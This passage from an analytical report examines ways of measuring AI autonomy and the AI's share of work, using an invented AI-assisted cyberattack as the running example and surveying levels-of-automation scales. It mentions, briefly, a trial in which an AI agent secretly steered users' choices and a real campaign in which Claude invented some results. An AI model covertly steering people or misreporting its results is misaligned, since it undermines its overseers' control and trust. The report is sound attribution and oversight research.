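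The bands still did not specify what the 95 per cent was a share of, and the authors filled in the form themselves. One team wrote in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that its paper was "only 95% autonomous". People had selected the ideas, prompted the AI during the work and toned down its overoptimistic claims. Since 95 per cent was also the cut-off for the top band, the team may have been naming that category rather than reporting a calculated share.

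### Decision points

The share by decisions is the number of decision points credited to the AI divided by the total. It comes closest to measuring control, but an analyst needs a readable transcript and considerable judgement to calculate it. In the invented attack, the criminal decided which company to attack, whether to break in, whether to continue into the finance system, when to stop, and how much money to demand. The agent decided which systems to scan, which flaws to pursue, how to exploit them, which passwords to try, which machines to move to, which databases to open, and which files to copy.

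That list could be longer. If the agent tried 30 passwords and the analyst counted each as a decision, the agent would have made 36 of 41 decisions, or 88 per cent. The decisions also differ in importance. If the analyst gives triple weight to the four that determined who got hurt and how badly (the choice of company, the decision to break in, the choice of files and the size of the demand), the agent's share falls from 58 per cent to 45, because it made only one of them, the choice of files. There are precedents for weighting, such as Anthropic's Economic Index, which weighted tasks by their importance and by Claude's success rate to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could do. But there are no agreed weights for attacks, and an analyst who weights decisions should publish the unweighted count too.

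When there are too many sessions for people to read, a model has to classify them, as in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against telemetry, and more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. The attribution of decisions is harder to confirm because telemetry doesn't record who made them. The AI's share of actions also changed very little even when there was a large change in who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. If each prompt counts as one human action, Claude's share of the actions was about 89 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second.

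Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, went further and tried to trace who had shaped the goal of a conversation. Their system, CoTrace, uses a model to break the goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check in the finished result. It labels each thing a speaker does as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and scores how much each of these acts influenced each requirement. A speaker's contribution to a requirement in a given role is the sum of those scores:

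contribution = sum of (influence on the requirement) over all the speaker's acts in that role

In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping and models did 96 to 99 per cent of the execution. The same work could therefore be described as mostly human or almost entirely AI, depending on which share is counted. Kim and colleagues also compared ordinary chatbots with agents built to work more independently. In writing tasks, the agents created about 5 per cent of the requirements, compared with 33 per cent for the chatbots, and the gap was similar in data analysis. In these systems, the agents that worked more independently had less influence over what the work was for. The researchers checked CoTrace's steps by hand and found them over 90 per cent accurate, but they checked ordinary conversations and not attacks,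 where people may conceal their goals.

CoTrace also records indirect influence, such as when a person thinks of a new requirement after seeing an AI's draft. Such influence also makes it hard to divide credit for an attack whenever an agent proposes options and a person picks one. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured in 86 per cent of cases. Crediting those choices entirely to the people would overstate their share.

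Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, devised a measure for such cases. Their example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, while a person makes the final decision about each one. They define the human share as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains after an observer has seen the machine's recommendation, divided by the uncertainty before:

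human share = H(outcome, given the recommendation) ÷ H(outcome)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. Suppose an agent recommends attacking half of the companies it examines, and the criminal follows its advice, for or against, 90 per cent of the time. The entropy of the outcome is 1, and 0.47 remains once the advice is known, so the human share is 47 per cent. If the criminal follows the advice 99 per cent of the time, the human share falls to 8 per cent, even though the criminal still makes every final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's causal share is often low even when they have major functions.

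The formula needs probabilities from many similar decisions and assumes that they stay constant, so it is better suited to designing a system than to investigating a single attack. It also measures how much a person influences decisions, not how carefully they review them. A criminal who checked every recommendation thoroughly and always agreed would score zero, while one who tossed a coin each time would score 100 per cent.

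### Human labour replaced

Some estimates compare the operation with an imaginary one in which people did everything:

AI share = (hours people would have needed − hours people spent) ÷ hours people would have needed

Graham's comparison of Claude with a ten-person team is an estimate of this kind. The formula measures how much time AI saves the attacker. Cutting 80 hours to six lets the attacker carry out about 13 attacks in the time one used to take. But the percentage understates the effect of further savings. If the attacker needed only three hours, the share would rise by less than four points, from 92.5 to 96 per cent, but the number of possible attacks would double.

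An expert has to estimate the 80 hours because no log contains them. Halving the estimate gives a share of 85 per cent, and doubling it gives 96 per cent. The estimate should assume that people would have had ordinary tools, such as a scanner. If it assumed that they would send the scanner's 1,500 requests by hand and need 400 hours, the share would be 98.5 per cent, and the AI would get credit for time that scanners have saved people for decades.

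Surveying the people who did the work is not much more reliable, and attackers don't answer surveys. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys about AI use, and recommended larger samples, different framing and finer answer options.

The comparison also assumes that people without AI would have done the same work. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" inside AI companies because having AI changes what work a company does. The same is true of criminals. An agent may read 50,000 stolen emails that no gang would have read. If the baseline includes the months people would need to read them, the AI gets credit for replacing work that nobody would have done.

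### Contribution to success

None of these measures shows how much the AI mattered to the result. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide the credit for a joint result that is now standard in game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another. It starts with a value for every possible group of participants, including the empty group. For an attack, the value can be the chance of success. In the invented case, the chance is 0 if neither takes part, 0.3 for the criminal alone, 0 for the agent alone (nobody would have given it a target) and 0.8 for both together.

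Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the chance rises when they join. If the criminal joins first, the chance goes from 0 to 0.3, and then the agent raises it by another 0.5. If the agent joins first, it adds nothing, and then the criminal adds the full 0.8. The Shapley value is the average over all the possible orders:

criminal = (0.3 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.55

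agent = (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.8. To turn them into shares, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a paper on training teams of AI agents, divides each value by the total. The agent's share is 0.25 ÷ 0.8, or 31 per cent.

With more participants the same idea gives a longer formula. If n is the number of participants, v(S) is the value of a group S, and |S| is the number of members in it, participant i gets

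φ(i) = the sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining them.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that Shapley values are popular because they are the only way of dividing credit that satisfies four conditions of fairness. The credits add up to the total. Participants who contribute equally to every group get equal credit. A participant who never adds anything gets nothing. If the same participants take part in two games, each participant's credit for both together is the sum of their credits for each.

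A simpler method is to remove one participant and measure how much the chance of success falls. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns credit to AI agents in roughly this way during training. Removing the agent lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, a fall of 62.5 per cent. Removing the criminal lowers it to zero, a fall of 100 per cent. These percentages add up to 162.5, so they can't be shares of one total, but they do show that the operation could have succeeded without the agent but not without the criminal.

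Researchers who train AI agents can run the same task thousands of times with different teams. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates the values exactly for small groups and samples joining orders at random for larger ones. An investigator has only one attack, which either succeeded or failed. To learn the criminal's chance of succeeding alone, the same person, with the same skills and no agent, would have to attack the same network in the state it was in that day. The calculation needs four such chances for two participants, and 16 if the scanner and the harness's author also count as participants.

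The Shapley value also depends on what the agent could have done alone, even if the attackers never used that ability. Suppose the agent could have found a target and succeeded by itself with a probability of 0.6, but the attack itself was unchanged. The agent's Shapley value would rise to (0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and its share would rise from 31 to 69 per cent. A reported rise in AI contribution could therefore reflect better models, even if criminals directed them as closely as before.

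AI can also contribute a lot without much autonomy. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found in 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. METR also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of the work. The 80 per cent is a share of the speed-up only. If the pace doubled, the speed-up is half of all the progress, so AI's share of the total would be about 40 per cent.

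### Preparation

The calculations so far leave out the time spent building the criminal's harness. Suppose it took 120 hours to build and the criminal uses it for 30 attacks. Spread evenly, that adds four human hours to each attack, which lowers the AI share by time from 62.5 to 50 per cent and the share by labour replaced to 87.5 per cent. If all 120 hours are counted towards this one attack, the share by time is 7 per cent and the share by labour replaced is minus 57.5 per cent, because the criminal spent 126 hours to avoid spending 80.

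Mayoral-Vilches argues for including such work. In XBOW's case, people designed the prompts, connected the attack tools, guided the decision logic and spent months tuning the system, so he credits the result to people and AI together. But even if an investigator knows how long the building took, they can't tell how many attacks to spread that time over until the attacker stops. The attacker may also have downloaded the harness or had a model write it, in which case the investigator would need to calculate the AI's share of the 120 hours too.

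The count also needs a cutoff, or the scanner's developers and the engineers who trained the model would get a share too. Tian and Narayanan include earlier work when it clarifies the task that people gave the AI, the guidance they supplied or the effort of using its output, but they don't trace the origin of every preceding idea. For an attack, a similar rule would include what the attackers built or adapted for the purpose and exclude general tools that anyone can get. It is probably best to report preparation separately, with the hours if known, and leave it out of the percentage.

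### Recording roles without a percentage

Mathematicians now constantly face the question of how to credit AI, and several of their proposals from 2026 avoid a single number. Tian and Narayanan consider a percentage both hard to calculate and unnecessary. They record AI's part in four stages. For the problem, they note whether people formulated it, AI refined it, or AI originated it. For the solution, they distinguish a direct prompt, a sustained exchange and an automated search. Verification has separate scales for reasoning and computation, and a last scale covers who wrote the explanation. The stages can also be recorded for a single component, such as one lemma (a smaller result used in a proof), because a short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. Tian and Narayanan warn that contributions can depend on each other. For example, a person's reformulation may make an AI's lemma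 possible, which in turn makes the rest of the person's proof possible, and no division of the steps captures that dependence.

*Recursive Reasoning Exploration* proposes attributing six kinds of contribution separately: formulating the problem, drafting the argument, implementing it, checking it, interpreting it and accepting it. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) proposes disclosure levels based on where AI enters the justification of a result, starting at L0 for no generative AI. Outside mathematics, *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) introduces an index of human and AI contributions to audio descriptions of videos. The index covers the text, its timing, the type of playback and the voice, because a word count would miss the last three.

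An investigator could describe the invented attack in the same way: the criminal chose the victim, approved the break-in and set the price; the agent found the flaw and selected the files; and a script did most of the scanning. Readers are much less likely to misread this description than the figure of 92 per cent, although it is harder to quote.

These records depend on people filling them in honestly. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration of June 2026 asks mathematicians to disclose their tools and computing resources in their papers. But *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if the profession devalues theorems proved with AI help, it will penalise honest authors and reward those who keep quiet. Companies that sell AI for security instead have an incentive to credit the AI with as much as they can. Both incentives are reasons to want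 the log as well as the summary.

Even a perfect record of who did what would not show how guilty a criminal is, because guilt is not proportional to the share of the actions they typed. The Leiden Declaration assigns credit and responsibility to people, however much of the work their tools did. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that tracing who contributed what cannot determine who is responsible when an AI-shaped judgement causes harm.

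### What a percentage must state

Readers can check an AI share only if the report gives the unit counted, the rule for splitting or grouping units, the stages and targets covered, and both numbers in the fraction. The report also has to explain how the count treats scripts, preparation and failed work, which records the count draws on, and who or what decided the doubtful cases. If the total includes an estimate, such as the hours people would have needed, the share should be given as a range.

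A report can state all this in a few sentences. For the invented attack, it might say: "From the first scan to the last copied file, the harness log contains 485 commands and tool calls, including failed ones. The agent issued 460 of them (95 per cent) and the operator 25. We excluded 1,500 requests from a scanner that the agent started, and we don't know how long the harness took to build." This count leaves out the 15 commands that the criminal typed while choosing the victim and using the data, which would lower the share to 92 per cent. A reader can see that they were left out and add them back.

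## What do the classic levels of automation measure, and why are they disputed?

Instead of calculating a share, which requires a denominator, an investigator could rank an operation on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Engineers have used such scales since 1978, but they built most of them to plan machines rather than to find out what a machine had done, and some in the field want to drop them.

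### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled vehicles that search for objects underwater and handle them. They listed ten ways in which a person and a computer could share a decision:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the action over to the computer |
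| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
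| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

The scale rates each decision separately, so on the same dive a vehicle could be at level 7 while it follows a route and at level 2 while the operator decides what to pick up. An engineer would normally assign the levels while planning the vehicle, but anyone with a good record of a decision could assign its level afterwards.

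Up to level 5 the computer does nothing without a person, so the person is in the loop. At level 6 the person is on the loop, meaning the computer acts unless the person stops it. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action too late to stop it, if at all. The experienced Claude Code users who approved fewer actions but interrupted more often had roughly moved from level 5 to level 6.

The scale measures several different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer contributes to the choice, while levels 5 and 6 differ in how the person can block the computer's choice. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards, so an attacker could move an agent from level 7 to level 8 by turning off its notifications. Level 10 also depends on who started the job.

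None of the levels requires the machine to make a choice that nobody specified in advance. In Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, a student was building a robot arm that could unscrew a nut. An operator taught it the steps and pressed a button. The arm turned the nut, pulled on it, and turned it again if the resistance showed it was still attached. Once the nut was off, the arm returned control to the operator. That puts the arm at about level 7, although a person had written the rule for every step. A vulnerability scanner on a timer would rank just as high, so a high level is evidence of automation but not necessarily autonomy.

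### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and rates the level of automation of each separately. In a hospital, for example, a monitor might flag abnormal symptoms, a program might combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and a pump might deliver the drug. A doctor could accept the automatic diagnosis and still choose the treatment without help.

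The result is a profile with four ratings. In the invented attack where a criminal approved the break-in and then went to bed, the agent would rate high on acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the break-in. It would rate in the middle on deciding what to do, because it proposed two ways in and waited for approval. A single rating would hide the criminal's part in that decision.

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a planning tool for deciding which functions to automate and how far, so designers rate a system before they build it. They then consider how each choice would affect the operators' workload, awareness and skills, how reliable the automation would be, and how serious its mistakes would be.

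The 2000 paper also includes a revised list of the ten levels. A computer that suggests a single option is at level 3 in the 1978 version but at level 4 in the 2000 version, where a level 3 computer narrows the options to a few. Anyone who gives a level in an incident report therefore has to name the version.

### Driving automation

SAE J3016, a standard from an association of vehicle engineers called SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, which the US road safety regulator has adopted. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, but the driver still has to watch the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver has to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system also works only under certain conditions, but it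 can bring the car to a safe stop without the driver. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature to work, without measuring how drivers use it on the road. Suppose a driver uses a Level 2 feature for 40 kilometres and reads a phone for ten of them. The feature is still Level 2 during those ten kilometres, even though nobody is supervising it. The level specifies what the driver is supposed to do, which is autonomy by design. To find out what the driver did, an investigator needs records of the trip, such as when the driver took back control.

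*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* notes that a driver's responsibilities change with the type of automation engaged, and that consumers are often confused about what their cars can do. It proposes telling them only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the standard leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car's most important intervention on a trip could therefore come from a system that has no effect on its level of automation.

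### Missions and their surroundings

ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from the US standards institute NIST, rates an unmanned system in a particular mission and environment on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex the mission is and how complex the environment is. Developers can use it beforehand to specify what a robot should achieve, and testers can use it to assess the robot after a trial.

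The extra axes matter when an easy job makes a system look independent. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided is more independent than one that needs help twice while searching a burning building, but the second robot has done something much harder. Similarly, an agent that breaks into an unprotected test server alone may be less impressive than one that gets into a well-defended bank with two approvals. ALFUS records difficulty and independence separately, but anyone who wants one overall level has to decide how much extra difficulty makes up for a request for help.

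| Scale | What it rates | Who assigns the rating | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | One decision | Designers or researchers | Usually before |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Each of four functions | Designers | Before |
| SAE J3016 | A driving feature | The manufacturer | Before |
| ALFUS | A system in a stated mission and environment | Developers or testers | Before, or after a trial |

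### The case for dropping levels

The strongest official criticism came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy, after a task force reviewed many of the department-funded studies on them.

The argument is that the 1970s levels were meant to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. The armed forces turned them into development plans, in which each level was a stage for engineers to reach. Such a plan assumes that a vehicle operates at one level for the whole mission. But a drone can navigate by itself while one person studies its pictures and another chooses where it goes next. It is then at several levels at once, and the combination may change between take-off, flight and landing.

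The task force also argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the people who work with it. Designers then add functions to the machine without planning how people will supervise it, and the military has to fill the gaps with extra staff. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by drones, partly because commanders demanded far more flights than the designers had expected. An aircraft with nobody on board can therefore need a lot of human work that the level of its autopilot doesn't measure.

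The task force proposed replacing levels with three questions about a system: which functions are assigned to the computer and which to each person, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how that division changes during the mission; and what the designers gave up to achieve it. An investigator could use the first two questions almost unchanged.

The task force also wrote that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and compared such systems to soldiers, who never act with complete autonomy either. This claim is less useful, because if an order given weeks earlier counts as supervision, the word covers both an operator who approves every break-in and one who leaves the agent running and forgets about it.

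Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the board's argument in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013). They distinguish self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because the agency didn't fully trust their abilities and had a large team of engineers control them closely. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case had the opposite problem with Claude, which worked for hours without direction but invented some of its results. Ranking the rovers against Claude on one scale requires first choosing which property the scale measures.

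They add seven objections to levels. Several concern what designers need, such as guidance on building software or on teamwork between people and machines, and an investigator can set those aside. Four others affect measurement. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. Levels "aren't consistently ordinal", because it isn't always clear which of two actions is higher on the scale. They encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. They also leave out context, so even a thermostat can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough.

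These are good arguments against giving a whole system one level, but the two reviews behind them aren't independent. Bradshaw and colleagues build on the board's report, which cites earlier work by David Woods, one of their co-authors. The board's account of the levels' original purpose is also useful to an investigator. If the levels began as a vocabulary for what was happening at a given moment, using them to describe one decision in a finished attack is closer to that purpose than using them in development plans was.

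### Evidence that levels predict something

Levels of automation are probably not meaningless if they predict how well people and machines perform together. Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested whether they do in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and finding faults in an industrial process. They counted a degree of automation as higher if the machine took over more of a function, or took over a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

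The experiments had measured different things, and few reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch's team converted everything to ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting two results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is:

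tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

For example, if performance was worst at the lowest of three degrees of automation, best at the middle one and in between at the highest, two of the three pairs of degrees are in the same order in both rankings and one is in the opposite order. Tau is then (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Tau is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

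| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and a person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus helped while it worked and hurt when it broke down. The results for workload and awareness were only borderline significant. The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing a machine that only analysed information with one that also selected the action. In those experiments, tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although only two of the six seem to have measured the latter. Onnasch's team thought the most promising explanation was that people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

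This suggests that in an attack, the step at which the agent begins to choose actions matters more than most other steps up a scale. An operator who has left those choices to the agent may also struggle to take over when it gets stuck. But none of the experiments involved attackers. The experimenters also set the degree of automation themselves, so the results don't show whether an outsider could infer it from a log.

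The effects don't always rise or fall steadily with the level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, one of the experiments in the meta-analysis, found that performance was worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either worked alone.

Onnasch's team also described a comparison they could not make. Suppose one agent analyses all the information and leaves the choice of action entirely to a person, while another analyses only part of the information but chooses the action itself. To say which is more automated overall, someone would have to know how much automatic analysis is equivalent to a given amount of automatic choice, and the researchers doubted that anyone could. None of the 18 experiments contained such a pair, but investigators comparing two real attacks could easily come across one.

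### The exchange that Kaber began

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber on levels of automation, with replies from other specialists. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber listed several criticisms of the levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. He also conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results.

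He still wanted to keep levels, because they were handy and designers had nothing better, but he thought they needed more detail. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, restated the aim as describing how people respond to each level, so that researchers could build more detailed design frameworks. He used SAE's scale as an example and argued that Level 3 should involve the driver more in navigation and monitoring.

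Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces such as nuclear plants, thought that more detail would not help if the concept itself was faulty. They objected that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students. In those four, tau for normal performance was −0.82, 0, 0 and 1. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, more automation had no clear effect on performance or workload and was associated with better rather than worse situation awareness.

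This is a good reason not to apply the average results to experts. It is weaker evidence that levels make no difference to experts, because results that are not statistically significant count as zero, and small experiments often miss real effects. Onnasch's team acknowledged that their method may have understated the trends for a similar reason.

Jamieson and Skraaning's practical examples are more damaging for anyone who wants to describe an operation. Several airlines had introduced policies with fixed levels of cockpit automation. But pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and some of the airlines concluded that the levels were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Those airlines dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked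 whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Attackers can also combine settings, for instance by requiring approval for break-ins but not for trying stolen passwords.

Wickens (2017) defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. He is not a neutral judge, since he helped write both the four-function model and the meta-analysis, but his claim covers only some of the concerns and only the model's use in design. Endsley takes a similar position in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. She keeps the level of automation as one of the choices designers make, along with which functions to automate and when.

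Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, was less hopeful. According to EE World, he thought a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. John Lee, another contributor, thought that looking at these systems from several perspectives might work better than refining the single question of who does what.

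Nearly all of this dispute is about prediction and design. If levels predict poorly how operators will perform, engineers have a reason to stop designing with them. An investigator who writes that an agent waited for approval before a break-in is describing what happened, so the evidence about prediction hardly affects that use. The airlines' discovery is more relevant to investigators, because it means that even an accurate record of who did what may not fit on one scale.

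### Why ranks cannot be averaged

Level numbers show only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are. On the 1978 scale, the step from 2 to 3 adds a suggestion, while the step from 5 to 6 means that the computer goes ahead if the person does nothing. Nobody has shown that these steps are equal, and there is no obvious unit for comparing them.

Averaging treats every step as equal. Take the invented attack with 12 decision points from the discussion of AI shares. The criminal made three decisions alone (which company to attack, when to stop and how much to demand), which puts them at level 1. Suppose the agent proposed the break-in and the move into the finance system, and the criminal approved both, at level 5. The agent made the other seven decisions and recorded them in a log that the criminal could consult, at level 8. The average is:

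(3 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 7 × 8) ÷ 12 = 5.75

The mean rounds to 6, which describes an agent that announces each action and gives the criminal time to stop it. That never happened in this attack. The median, the middle value when all the levels are in order, doesn't assume equal steps between levels. But here it is 8, which doesn't reflect any of the five decisions that the criminal made or approved.

Which of two attacks has the higher average can also depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose attack A had two decisions, both at level 5, while attack B had one at level 2 and one at level 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so A looks more automated. But the numbers give only the order of the levels, so Sheridan and Verplank could just as well have labelled their top four levels 12 to 15. Level 7 would then become 12, B's average would rise to 7, and B would look more automated.

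Claims about trends have the same problem. If the average level in incident reports rose from 4 to 6 in one year and from 6 to 8 in the next, nobody could conclude that autonomy had risen by the same amount in both years, or that it had doubled over the two. Counting the decisions at each level is legitimate, because a count doesn't depend on the distance between levels. But a result such as "seven of 12 decisions at level 8" still depends on what counts as a decision.

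### Levels in a finished operation

The 1978 scale works well for describing individual decisions. In Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, people chose the targets (level 1), and Claude stopped before each break-in until an operator approved it (level 5). Claude sorted the stolen data by value and people made the final choice about what to take (roughly level 3). Most individual steps in the reconnaissance were probably at level 7 or above. The use of stolen passwords has no rating here, because Anthropic describes the required approvals in two different ways. A reader learns more from these ratings than from "80 to 90 per cent", and can see where the account is unclear.

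Assigning a level requires evidence about what would have happened as well as what did. An agent that waits for approval (level 5) and one that proceeds after a minute unless somebody objects (level 6) will leave similar logs if the operator always agrees within seconds. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the harness's settings or a case in which nobody answered. The victim's telemetry wouldn't help, because a given command looks the same at every level.

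The other scales help in narrower ways. The four functions help describe a decision that the agent and the operator shared, such as a break-in that the agent researched and the operator approved. An SAE-style rating suits the attackers' harness because it describes what they built the system to do alone, but it can't replace a record of how they used it. ALFUS is a reminder to describe the target's difficulty, which neither a level nor an AI share includes.

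None of these scales can give a single level for a whole operation or measure how much of the work the AI did. They can sometimes rank two operations if the same decisions occur in both. For example, a later campaign would be more automated than the 2025 one if its agent broke in without approval and every other decision was at the same level or higher. But if people also took back the choice of which systems to scan, the levels alone couldn't determine which campaign was more automated.

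## Do the newer scales for AI agents and AI attacks work better?

Since early 2025, researchers and security companies have published about ten new scales of autonomy, most with five or six levels. They designed the scales for AI agents, so the levels mention actions that an investigator could look for in a log, such as approving a plan or supplying a password. But like the engineers before them, most wanted to classify a system before anyone used it. They also ranked different properties, so the same attack can be at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

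### Scales for agents

Feng and colleagues rank an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
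| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency stop |

They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic effects of generative AI), to show that developers can choose the level. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report without anyone steering it.

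In this scheme the user can be another AI agent. A sub-agent that takes orders at every step from a controlling agent is therefore at level 1, even if no person is involved. To learn about human direction, an investigator has to rate the system as a whole, treating the people outside it as the user. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar rule to capability. They rated each sub-agent in their data engineering system 3 out of 5, but rated the whole system 4 because it could break a goal into parts and coordinate the work.

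Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals (level 4), then advice (level 3), and so on until the agent succeeds. But an agent can fail the first round either because it can't do the tasks or because its developers made it wait for permission. Two agents that failed for these different reasons might both pass once someone gives approvals, and both would then be at level 4. So the test partly mixes capability with design, which the scale is meant to keep separate.

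*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents. At A.0 the agent can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At A.1 it can do one task automatically, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything under certain conditions, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight. The lower levels depend heavily on how many tasks the agent can do, and the higher ones on how involved people are. A program that does one narrow job with nobody watching could therefore arguably be rated either A.1 or A.5.

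Zheng and colleagues use two scales, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for permission (A1 to A5, unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A levels). The permission levels describe how involved a person stays, from hands on (A1) through instructions on, eyes on and mind on to mind off (A5). A reviewer rates the agent's capability, which sets the maximum permission, and then lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. One of their systems helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Anyone who saw only the system's behaviour would probably underestimate its capability.

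*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy and invites discussion of them. Reavis is chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that has no official standard for autonomy levels. At level 0, the AI only informs people. At level 1, a person approves every action, and at level 2, a person approves a whole plan. At level 3, the agent acts freely within set limits and asks when it reaches one. At level 4, people only watch for anomalies, and at level 5, the agent can set its own goals.

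### Scales for attacks

Mayoral-Vilches adapted the driving levels to security testing and lists four functions that an AI might perform: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (dealing with the flaws it has found). At levels 0 and 1, people do all four. At level 2, the AI helps to plan. At level 3, it plans, scans and exploits, but people handle unusual cases. Level 4 adds mitigation, and level 5 requires the AI to do all four under all conditions without people. In June 2025 he wrote that no system had reached level 5, and his example of level 4 was CAI, which his own team builds.

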